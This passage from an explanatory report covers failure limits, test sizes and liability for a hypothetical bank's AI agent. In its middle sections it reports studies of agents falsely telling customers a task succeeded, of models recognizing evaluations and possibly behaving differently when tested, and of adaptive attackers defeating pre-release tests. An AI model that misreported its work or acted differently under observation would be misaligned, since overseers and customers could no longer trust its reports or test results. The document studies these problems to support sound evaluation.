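Choosing either filter implies an answer to this comparison. If we assume a wrongful refusal costs $5 because the customer has to talk to a person instead, the strict filter is worthwhile when a missed refusal costs more than $800. If a theft costs a customer $10,000 and 1 missed refusal in 20 leads to one, a missed refusal costs $500 on average and the loose filter is better. If 1 in 10 leads to a theft, the average is $1,000 and the strict filter is better.

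The $5 is also an average, and a wrongful refusal costs far more if the customer is trying to block a stolen card at night.

The break-even point depends on how common harmful requests are. With 10,000 a year, the strict filter would be the better choice if a missed refusal were worse than about 16 wrongful ones. With 100 a year, a missed refusal would have to be worse than about 1,600 wrongful ones. The bank doesn't know well how many harmful requests it gets, because it can count only the ones someone has noticed.

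The bank could use both filters. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests come in the 50,000 conversations about passwords, phone numbers and other account security. The strict filter is better in those conversations if a missed refusal is worse than about 10 wrongful ones, but in all the others only if a missed refusal is worse than about 760. Using the strict filter for account security and the loose one elsewhere gives 60 missed refusals and about 2,400 wrongful ones a year. That is nearly as safe as using the strict filter everywhere, with about a quarter of the wrongful refusals.

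The bank would then set separate limits for the two groups of conversations, with a maximum for each type of refusal failure.

### Which assumption matters most?

For each type of error, one assumption is much more uncertain than the rest:

| Result | Uncertain input | Values tried | Result for each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on conversations with a fabrication | Share of fabrications that cause serious harm | 1 in 20, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 | 0.04%, 0.2%, 2% |
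| Limit on wrong payments the agent attempts, per tool call | Share that review catches | 80%, 95%, 99% | 5 in 100,000, 2 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals that one missed refusal must outweigh | Harmful requests a year | 10,000, 1,000, 100 | 16, 160, 1,600 |

The number of harmful requests has the largest effect in this table only because it has the widest range of values, and those values are also guesses. For errors of the same size, the catch rate matters most. If it is 5% lower than the bank believed (about 90% instead of 95%), the agent's limit roughly halves. A 5% error in any other input changes the corresponding result by at most about 10%.

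The bank should therefore check the catch rate first. It should also keep the limit on wrong payments that get past review, since that limit doesn't depend on the catch rate. If the reviewer catches fewer wrong payments than expected, the bank has to tighten the agent's limit or improve the review.

The limits also depend on the board's choices. For example, doubling the number of serious harms it accepts from 20 to 40 doubles the fabrication limit. The number of harms to accept is a value judgment, so testing can't show that it is wrong.

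### Bajaj's failure budget

The bank now has several separate limits. Some people would prefer a single score in which worse failures count for more. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, an August paper by an independent researcher, proposes a "failure budget" that works this way. Each use of AI belongs to one of four classes, and each class has a maximum number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests:

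| Class | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document search | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototype | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

The proposal has strengths. It has an exposure unit and lets two uses of the same model have different limits. Bajaj also wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to choose the class together before anyone picks a model, which makes it harder to fit the limit to a model the company already likes.

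The paper's main example contains an error. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests against a limit of 1, so the assistant has used 5% of its budget. Bajaj reports 50% and gives the assistant a "warning" status. Under the paper's thresholds, a warning starts at 80%, and 5% counts as "healthy". The figure for a customer chatbot in the same table, 0.16%, follows the formula.

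With the correct figure, the assistant could have 26 critical failures in a month without reaching the warning level, and 33 without exceeding its budget. The example therefore doesn't support Bajaj's point that severity weights draw attention to a small number of serious failures.

#### Are the severity weights reasonable?

Under Bajaj's weights, one critical failure is only six times as bad as a low-severity one. If the bank's agent gives the wrong opening hours, the customer might lose $5 worth of time, while an irreversible wrong payment might cost $10,000, which is 2,000 times as much.

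Bajaj's customer-facing budget would allow the bank's agent 5,000 weighted failures a year, enough for more than 1,600 critical ones. The bank's calculation allowed 20 serious harms from fabrications and 2 irreversible wrong payments. If the agent reached its fabrication limit, with 20 critical failures and 1,980 low-severity ones, it would use only 21% of the budget.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses severity weights, of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but leaves safety out of its overall reliability score. An average can hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, so the paper treats any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

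Their safety score, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues also measure frequency and severity separately, so readers can use those figures to distinguish the two agents.

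Severity weights are most useful for errors that a company can correct, where six small errors may be as bad as one larger one. Irreversible errors need a separate limit.

A single class for each use of AI is also too coarse, because "customer-facing" would cover both the answers the bank's agent gives and the payments it sends. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) classifies uses by how independently the model acts and how much damage an error could do. Under this scheme, the bank could put unsupervised payments in a higher class than answers about opening hours. The scheme prescribes checks for each class, such as human review, but it doesn't provide error rates.

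#### What evidence supports the class limits?

Bajaj links the limit of 1 in 1,000 to high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, and says it is consistent with Basel requirements on model risk and with a threshold for customer harm set by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. These sources don't support the number:

- The AI Act leaves the acceptable error rate to the provider.
- The reference for Basel, the international standards for bank regulation, is actually to DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms. DORA's text, available from the law firm Hannes Snellman, tells each firm to set its own risk tolerance in line with its risk appetite.
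- The reference for the customer harm threshold is to a review numbered TR24/1, which Bajaj describes as a review of AI in financial services. The real TR24/1 is the FCA's review of retirement income advice.

Bajaj justifies the experimental class by saying that its failures harm nobody outside the company, but doesn't explain why the limit is 100 rather than 50 or 200. The paper gives no separate reasoning for the limits of 5 and 20. All four numbers are best read as one researcher's judgment. A company could use them as placeholders while it works out its own, but it shouldn't tell its board that they come from regulators.

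The formula also counts only observed failures. Bajaj's own study of 36 publicly documented AI incidents found that 19 set off no alert and came to light through audits, manual reviews or complaints. If a company notices only half of its failures, it has used twice as much of its budget as the formula shows. A team that stops looking will appear to have used none. The company can correct for this by having people check a random sample of requests and estimating the total number of failures from that sample.

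## How much testing shows that a limit is met?

The bank's agent may fabricate something in at most 0.2% of conversations. It may attempt a wrong payment in at most 20 in 100,000 tool calls, or 5 in 100,000 if its reviewer catches only 80% of them. The bank should fix the passing score before it tests the agent, as a device maker does when planning a trial. It also has to decide how many times to test the agent, because an agent that exceeds these limits can easily get through a short test without failing.

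### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean test, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

1. (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
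3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that it meets a limit, the bank needs to run about 3 divided by that limit trials and find no misbehavior in any of them. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank would need 1,500 trials for a limit of 0.2%, 15,000 for 2 in 10,000, and 60,000 for 5 in 100,000.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, uses 90%, which requires about 45 clean runs for a limit of 5%. At 95%, the same limit would require 59.

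Every failure raises the bound, so the bank needs more trials to pass:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials for 0.2% | Trials for 2 in 10,000 | Trials for 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1,500 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 2,400 | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 3,100 | 31,000 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 5,300 | 53,000 | 210,000 |

If the agent fabricates something in 1 of 1,500 conversations, the observed rate is 0.07%, a third of the limit. But the upper bound is 0.32%, so the agent hasn't passed.

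Running another 900 trials and accepting the agent if they are clean would give a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.2% would then pass about 7.4% of the time instead of 5%, and more often still if the bank kept extending the test. The bank can allow for extensions, but it has to plan them before it sees any results.

Retesting causes a similar problem. If a team tries ten versions of the agent, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

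### Releasing a bad agent or blocking a good one

A test can lead the bank to release a bad agent or to block a good one. The 95% confidence level controls only the first error. The table compares two tests for the 0.2% limit:

| Agent's true fabrication rate | Chance of passing 1,500 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing 9,700 trials, up to 12 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
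| 0.1% | 22% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 47% | Over 99% |
| 0.02% | 74% | Over 99% |

Both tests are equally likely to block an agent whose rate is at the limit, but the shorter one also blocks an agent whose rate is half the limit almost four times out of five. Under the bank's assumptions, such an agent would cause about 10 serious harms a year, compared with 40 for the staff who used to do the work. Blocking it would mean about 30 more serious harms a year, which is a good reason to pay for the longer test.

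### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers showed that testing can't establish the failure rates that aircraft software has to meet. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still be weak evidence of the true rate.

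Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't solve this problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one military control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

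A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence from before the fix. The bank likewise has to start counting clean trials again whenever it changes the agent's instructions or gets a new version of the model.

Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini, so the aircraft requirement isn't excessive. Engineers can therefore need a failure rate that they cannot demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, yet states that it is very hard to show extremely high reliability that way.

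Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls to 16 days. A company can also test a language model quickly by running thousands of copies at once, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of 1 in a billion needs 3 billion clean samples, which would cost $30 million even at one cent each.

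The bank's limits are far looser. A fabrication rate of 0.2% allows 2,000 fabrications a year, or about one every four hours. Testing can show that an agent meets a limit like this if the trials resemble real use and someone grades them correctly.

### What can other evidence add?

Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining tests with other evidence would help, but not enough to show that a system meets the strictest targets. Combining evidence can help a lot with looser targets.

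One way to reduce testing is to prove that some inputs can't cause the failure, and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes this for conventional programs. If engineers prove that a program works for all but a share *w* of its inputs, its overall failure rate is at most *w* times the failure rate on the remaining inputs. If *w* is below the limit, they don't need to test at all.

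The bank can use the same idea. Only 20,000 of the agent's 200,000 tool calls a year are payments. If a conventional program ensures that every other call can only read data, all the wrong payments must be among those 20,000. A limit of 5 in 100,000 calls then becomes 5 in 10,000 payments, and it takes 6,000 clean trials instead of 60,000 to show that the limit is met.

Checking a rule that must always hold provides another kind of evidence. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, asked AI agents to build simulations of machines from measurements. One agent's simulation of a battery-powered motor matched the measurements almost perfectly, including those from five experiments that no agent had seen. But in the first experiment, the simulated motor used 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which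 is physically impossible. Comparing energy in with energy out immediately revealed an error that more tests of the same kind would have missed.

The bank could similarly compare the agent's payments with the customers' confirmed instructions. This would catch a duplicate or missing payment even if the conversation looked convincing, but it would miss a payment to the wrong Smith if the customer had confirmed the wrong name.

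### When an AI grades the test

Reading 60,000 transcripts after every update would take people too long, so companies often use another AI model as a judge. The judge's own errors then distort the measured rate. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *r*, the judge flags this share of answers:

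*flagged* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*r* = (*flagged* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for accuracy and a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge.

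Suppose the bank's judge catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. If the agent fabricates in 0.2% of conversations, the judge correctly flags 0.18% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 0.998%. The measured rate is therefore 1.178%, about six times the true rate. The corrected rate is (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%.

But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. The corrected rate is 0.31% if the bank believes the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of good conversations instead of 1%, and 0.09% if it believes 1.1%. To measure the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to grade about 38,000 good conversations, and the bank uses a judge to avoid that much grading.

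This is far from normal practice. In one illustration by Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-graded examples are enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for comparing models' accuracy, but it is 50 times as wide as the bank's limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and estimated a false alarm rate of 3.2% from 3 mistakes in 94 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When the judge labeled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction formula gave a negative number, which the paper replaced with zero. If the bank did the same, it could report a misbehavior rate of zero for an agent that was over the limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes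 unstable when a judge is only slightly better than guessing, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero.

It's better to have people check everything the judge flags. In 10,000 conversations, the bank's judge would flag about 118, and people would confirm about 18 as fabrications. Dividing 18 by the 90% catch rate gives 20, or 0.2%. The false alarm rate no longer matters, and the bank needs to know only what share of fabrications the judge misses. It can estimate this by planting fabrications in test conversations. If the judge catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 95%, so the estimated number of fabrications is between 19 and 22. Planted fabrications may be easier to spot than real ones, so people should also read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed.

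### A judge that found nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that their employer runs to take orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check that included an AI judge passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction formula can't fix this, because a check that never flags anything gives a result of zero whether the agent is good or bad.

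The judge had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only three qualities: whether the agent understood the request, whether it used the brand's tone of voice, and whether it personalized its replies. It filed nearly all the notes about orders and carts under tone of voice. The final check ignored bad scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

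If the company had applied the rule of three to its clean result, it would have concluded that fewer than 3% of conversations had a defect. To allow for failures that the judge misses, the bank needs 3 / (limit × *s*) trials without a flag, where *s* is the share of failures the judge catches. For the 0.2% limit, that is about 1,700 trials if the judge catches 90% of failures. In another batch, the coffee company's check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%. At that rate, the bank would need about 6,800 trials.

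### Agents that falsely report success

An agent's claims about its own work can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 records of AI agents handling simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of these (36% of failures and about 6% of all tasks), they told the customer that they had succeeded, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

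GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, often using its reasoning to justify the claim instead of checking it. False claims of success made up only 3% of failures on the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, though Advani cautions that these tasks may have differed in other ways too. In a separate set of tasks with personal apps, agents that reported whether they had succeeded claimed success in 76% of their failures.

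Advani then asked five AI models to tell false successes from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A simple program that learned which words and phrases go with false success scored 0.83.

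When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of records, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published figures imply that false successes made up almost half of the records the judge checked but only about 7% of those the program checked. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of its records. The best judge's result was still poor, since random flagging would have caught 10%. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

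The bank can look in the database to find out whether a refund went through, so it doesn't need either method for that. It should grade tool calls by what happened to the account, and use judges only for errors that leave no such record, like a fabricated deadline.

### Why the rate in use may differ

**Trials aren't independent.** In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers put each question to each model three times. There were no safety failures in 81.7% of these sets, while several questions caused a failure every time. Suppose the bank's agent always fabricates an answer to 1 question in 500 and never to the others, so its rate is exactly 0.2%. The agent has a 5% chance of passing if the bank tests 1,500 different questions, but a 74% chance if the bank runs the same number of trials by testing 150 questions ten times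 each. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating safety from dependent records like these as an open problem.

**Users change.** Because a failure rate depends on the mix of questions, Littlewood and Strigini stress that test questions must match those users will ask. Suppose the agent fabricates in 2% of conversations about deadlines and 0.05% of others. If deadlines come up in 5% of conversations, the overall rate is 0.15%. If a new law raises that share to 15%, the overall rate becomes 0.34%, well over the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed.

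It's hard to show that such changes don't matter. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for office agents, varied the wording of its tasks and the number of steps agents could take. In 1,998 runs with three models, none of the 15 comparisons found a statistically significant effect, but most couldn't rule out a change of 5 percentage points, 25 times the bank's limit.

A test that worked on an old model may miss a new one's failures. Advani trained a detector on records from 2024 models, and it scored only 0.73 on records from newer ones because the wording of false claims had changed. The bank also can't assume that a more capable model is more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent capability gains across 15 models brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

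**Attackers look for failures.** A random sample shows how often ordinary customers run into a failure, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it repeatedly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test before release can limit the harm from an attacker who waits until the test is over. In one experiment, monitoring that continued after release cut security violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 tasks, partly because it stopped some of the tasks.

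**Models may recognize the test.** *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well be better at this. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, the effect on the results could be large. If an agent with a true fabrication rate of 0.3% recognized half of its test conversations and fabricated nothing in those, the bank would measure 0.15% and release it. Replaying real customers' conversations makes a test harder to recognize.

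### Estimating failures too rare to see

A failure that never appears in a company's tests might still appear among millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test question leads to a bad answer, even if that probability is one in a million. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. By extending this pattern, the researchers could predict bad behavior for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

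In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing dangerous advice, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has gone from −13.8 to −9.2, which is a third closer to zero. If it moves a third of the remaining distance with each further tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60. A company could learn from the first 10,000 questions that it has a problem, even if it hasn't seen any dangerous answers.

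The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. If real users ask a kind of question that was missing from the test, the worst question could be far more dangerous than forecast.

Testers can also split a rare event into steps. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, they start it at the beginning of each step and see whether it gets through. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the conclusion depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success, and the agent gets ten attempts in total, each at a single step. If every failure sends it back to the first step, its chance of finishing the task is at most 7 in 100 million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 2 in a million, roughly 30 times as high.

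The same difference affects what a clean test can show. Suppose testers run each of the four steps ten times, the agent fails every time, and the testers want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. These results justify that confidence for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the test, and the test can't confirm this.

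### What does it cost?

Safety tests for agents are usually much smaller than the bank needs. *AgentS4D* (2026) ran 20 combinations of models and software once on each of 328 cases. A combination with no failures would have an upper bound of 0.9% on its failure rate, which is more than four times the bank's fabrication limit. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, repeats its 212 tasks four times, but repeats add less information than new tasks.

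*V³AST-Bench* normally caps the spending of one of its agents at $1.50 per user request. If each of the bank's trials cost that much, a clean test would cost $2,250 for the 0.2% limit, $22,500 for 2 in 10,000 and $90,000 for 5 in 100,000. Grading could cost more, because a person who needed five minutes per trial would take 5,000 hours to grade 60,000 trials. A large bank could afford this once, but might have to repeat the test every few months when it gets a new model.

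Showing that one option is better than another can also take many runs. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what an agent should do after a failure, such as trying again or handing the task to another agent. When the best option succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the next, 128 runs of each were enough to identify it 97.9% of the time. When the gap was 6 points, 512 runs of each identified the best option less than 0.1% of the time. Their method is cautious, but they estimate that typical gaps of 5 to 10 points would take hundreds or thousands of runs per option.

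### Sampling after release

Since a test can't fully reproduce real use, the bank should keep measuring after release, and it could release the agent to a small share of its customers first. In 1,500 live conversations, an agent at the 0.2% limit would fabricate about 3 times. If 1 in 100 fabrications causes serious harm, the chance of seriously harming someone is about 3%. The board has to decide whether that is acceptable, but the risk is much smaller than if the bank gave the agent all 1,000,000 conversations at once.

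After a full release, staff could read 50 randomly chosen conversations a day, or about 1,500 a month. If an update raised the fabrication rate to 1%, they would find the first fabrication after two days on average, and within six days 95% of the time. The agent holds about 2,740 conversations a day, so by the end of the sixth day it would have fabricated something in about 160 of them. If the bank thinks that's too many, its staff would have to read more each day.

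Staff could find failures sooner by reading suspicious conversations first, but the bank would still need a random sample of the rest. Suppose a detector marks 10% of conversations as suspicious, and staff read 750 of those and 750 of the rest. They find 4 fabrications in the suspicious group and none in the other. The best estimate of the overall rate is about 0.05%, well under the bank's limit of 0.2%. But by the rule of three, the rate among the other 90% of conversations could still be as high as 0.4%, so the bank hasn't shown that it meets the limit.

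## Who bears the risk that remains?

If the bank's agent stays just within its 0.2% limit, it will still fabricate something in about 2,000 conversations a year, and about 20 customers will suffer serious harm. The board accepted this residual risk, but customers bear it unless someone makes the bank compensate them.

### Cheap for the bank, costly for its customers

A serious harm costs a customer $4,500 on average, so the 20 customers lose $90,000 a year in total. Suppose only 1 in 10 of them (an invented figure, like the others about the bank) works out what went wrong and complains, and the bank compensates those customers in full. The bank would then pay $9,000 a year, which it would barely notice, while a loss of $4,500 could wipe out a family's savings.

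A board that looked only at the bank's own losses would set a much looser limit. If it were willing to lose $90,000 a year on fabrications, the agent could fabricate something in 2% of conversations. About 200 customers would then suffer serious harm and lose a total of $900,000, of which the bank would repay a tenth.

Banks can easily overlook the losses their customers bear, because they usually express risk appetite in terms of their own earnings and capital. The Financial Stability Board tells them to take customers' interests into account when setting both the appetite and the limits, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A bank could mention its customers in the statement and still calculate every limit from its own losses.

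The draft European standard on AI risk management, from CEN and CENELEC, covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the organization itself. It may therefore not apply when a customer loses only money. A bank can still calculate a limit twice, once from its own losses and once from its customers', and adopt the stricter result.

### Who could have prevented the loss, and who pays?

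Suppose the agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to dispute a fraudulent payment, when she really has 60. She waits too long and loses $4,500. Another customer asks the agent to pay his landlord, and it sends the rent to someone else with the same surname. Four parties are involved in each case:

| | How they could prevent the loss | Position under contracts | Position under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
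| Model developer | Train the model to admit when it doesn't know | Owes the bank damages up to a cap | Often owes little for a purely financial loss |
| Bank | Look up deadlines in a database; show the payee's full account number | Owes customers what its terms promise | May have to compensate customers for careless misinformation and correct wrong transfers |
| Customer | Read the terms; check the payee | May have accepted a warning that AI makes mistakes | Bears whatever nobody else pays |
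| Third party, such as the landlord | Can do almost nothing | Has no contract with the developer, and perhaps none with the bank | Can pursue the tenant for the rent |

The bank is best placed to prevent both losses. It knows its own deadlines and its customers' payees, and the developer knows neither.

### What have courts decided about chatbots?

The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death in 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused to refund the difference between the fares.

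Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. A tribunal that hears small claims in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

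The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as specialist surgeons. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW obtained and published, the clinic argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts, but the court still held the clinic responsible. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, and the court treated this as proof that the clinic controlled what the chatbot said.

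The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition of the false claims. In effect, the court set a limit of zero on these particular claims, however accurate the chatbot is otherwise. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling wasn't final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, so companies would have to pay even if they were careful. That goes further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company with a written limit, test results and monitoring records could at least try to show that it took reasonable care, though *Moffatt* does not establish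 that this would be enough.

DLA Piper found no similar US decision. A California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else shares the blame.

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient toward a developer whose chatbot had given a user a wrong answer and promised to pay ¥100,000 if the answer was wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the promise didn't bind the developer. Song and Wang explain that the developer had met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and warning users about mistakes. The airline and the clinic had a weaker excuse because their chatbots were answering questions about their own businesses.

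A warning to users does little for third parties, who never see it. In another German case, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the legal protections for ordinary search results didn't apply.

### When the customer confirms a wrong payment

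Payment law often protects customers better than the law on misinformation does. In the US, for example, Regulation E requires banks to fix an incorrect electronic transfer from a consumer's account, so the tenant whose rent went to the wrong person would have a good chance of getting it back from the bank.

A bank's best safeguard against wrong payments by an AI agent is to ask the customer to confirm the payee's name and account number, but this could also shift the loss to the customer. If a customer taps "confirm" without noticing that the account number is wrong, the bank could argue that it followed the customer's instructions. The bank should count such payments toward its limit on wrong payments, even when it doesn't have to refund them. Otherwise, a confirmation screen that everyone taps through would make the agent look safer without preventing any wrong payments.

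### Caps and indemnities

Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the buyer paid over the previous year. Suppose the bank pays the model's developer $200,000 a year, and a faulty update causes 400 serious harms before anyone notices. The bank's customers lose $1.8 million. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, it would owe the bank at most $200,000, or 11% of the loss. The cap doesn't limit what customers can claim from the bank.

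Some large AI developers also promise to cover a customer's costs from certain legal claims. These indemnities mainly concern copyright, so they wouldn't help the bank with a fabricated deadline.

A cap this low gives the developer little financial reason to prevent errors that are expensive for the bank's customers. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap for updates that fail its acceptance tests, but a small pharmacy chain probably has to accept the standard terms. Either company can at least ask for notice before an update and the right to keep using the old version until the new one passes.

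### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

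It would help few of the bank's customers, because its recitals state that pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. Pure economic loss is a financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property. Applied to the errors discussed so far, the recitals suggest these results:

| Harm | Liability under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose puts a customer in hospital | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
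| An agent deletes someone's private photos | Yes, for material losses such as the cost of recovering them |
| An agent deletes files that someone uses for work | No |
| A fabricated deadline costs a customer $4,500 | No |
| A payment goes to the wrong account | Probably not, if the only loss is money |
| Software wrongly rejects more applicants from one group | Not for the discrimination itself |

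The first row is open to dispute because the directive's definition of a product excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. If the pharmacy's assistant invents a dose, the developer could argue that the answer is information, while the patient could argue that the software that produced it is defective. Courts will probably have to settle this.

People with purely financial losses can still sue under other laws, as Moffatt did. They usually have to show that the company was careless or broke a contract, which is hard for someone who can't see how the system works.

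Customers covered by the directive may find it easier to get evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult, and can order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. That evidence could include test results and records of breaches. A developer that knew its model was over its own limit and released it anyway would find it hard to defend itself in court.

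Over the summer, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three EU countries that had finished putting the directive into national law, twelve with draft legislation, and five with no known public progress.

### Can the bank insure the rest?

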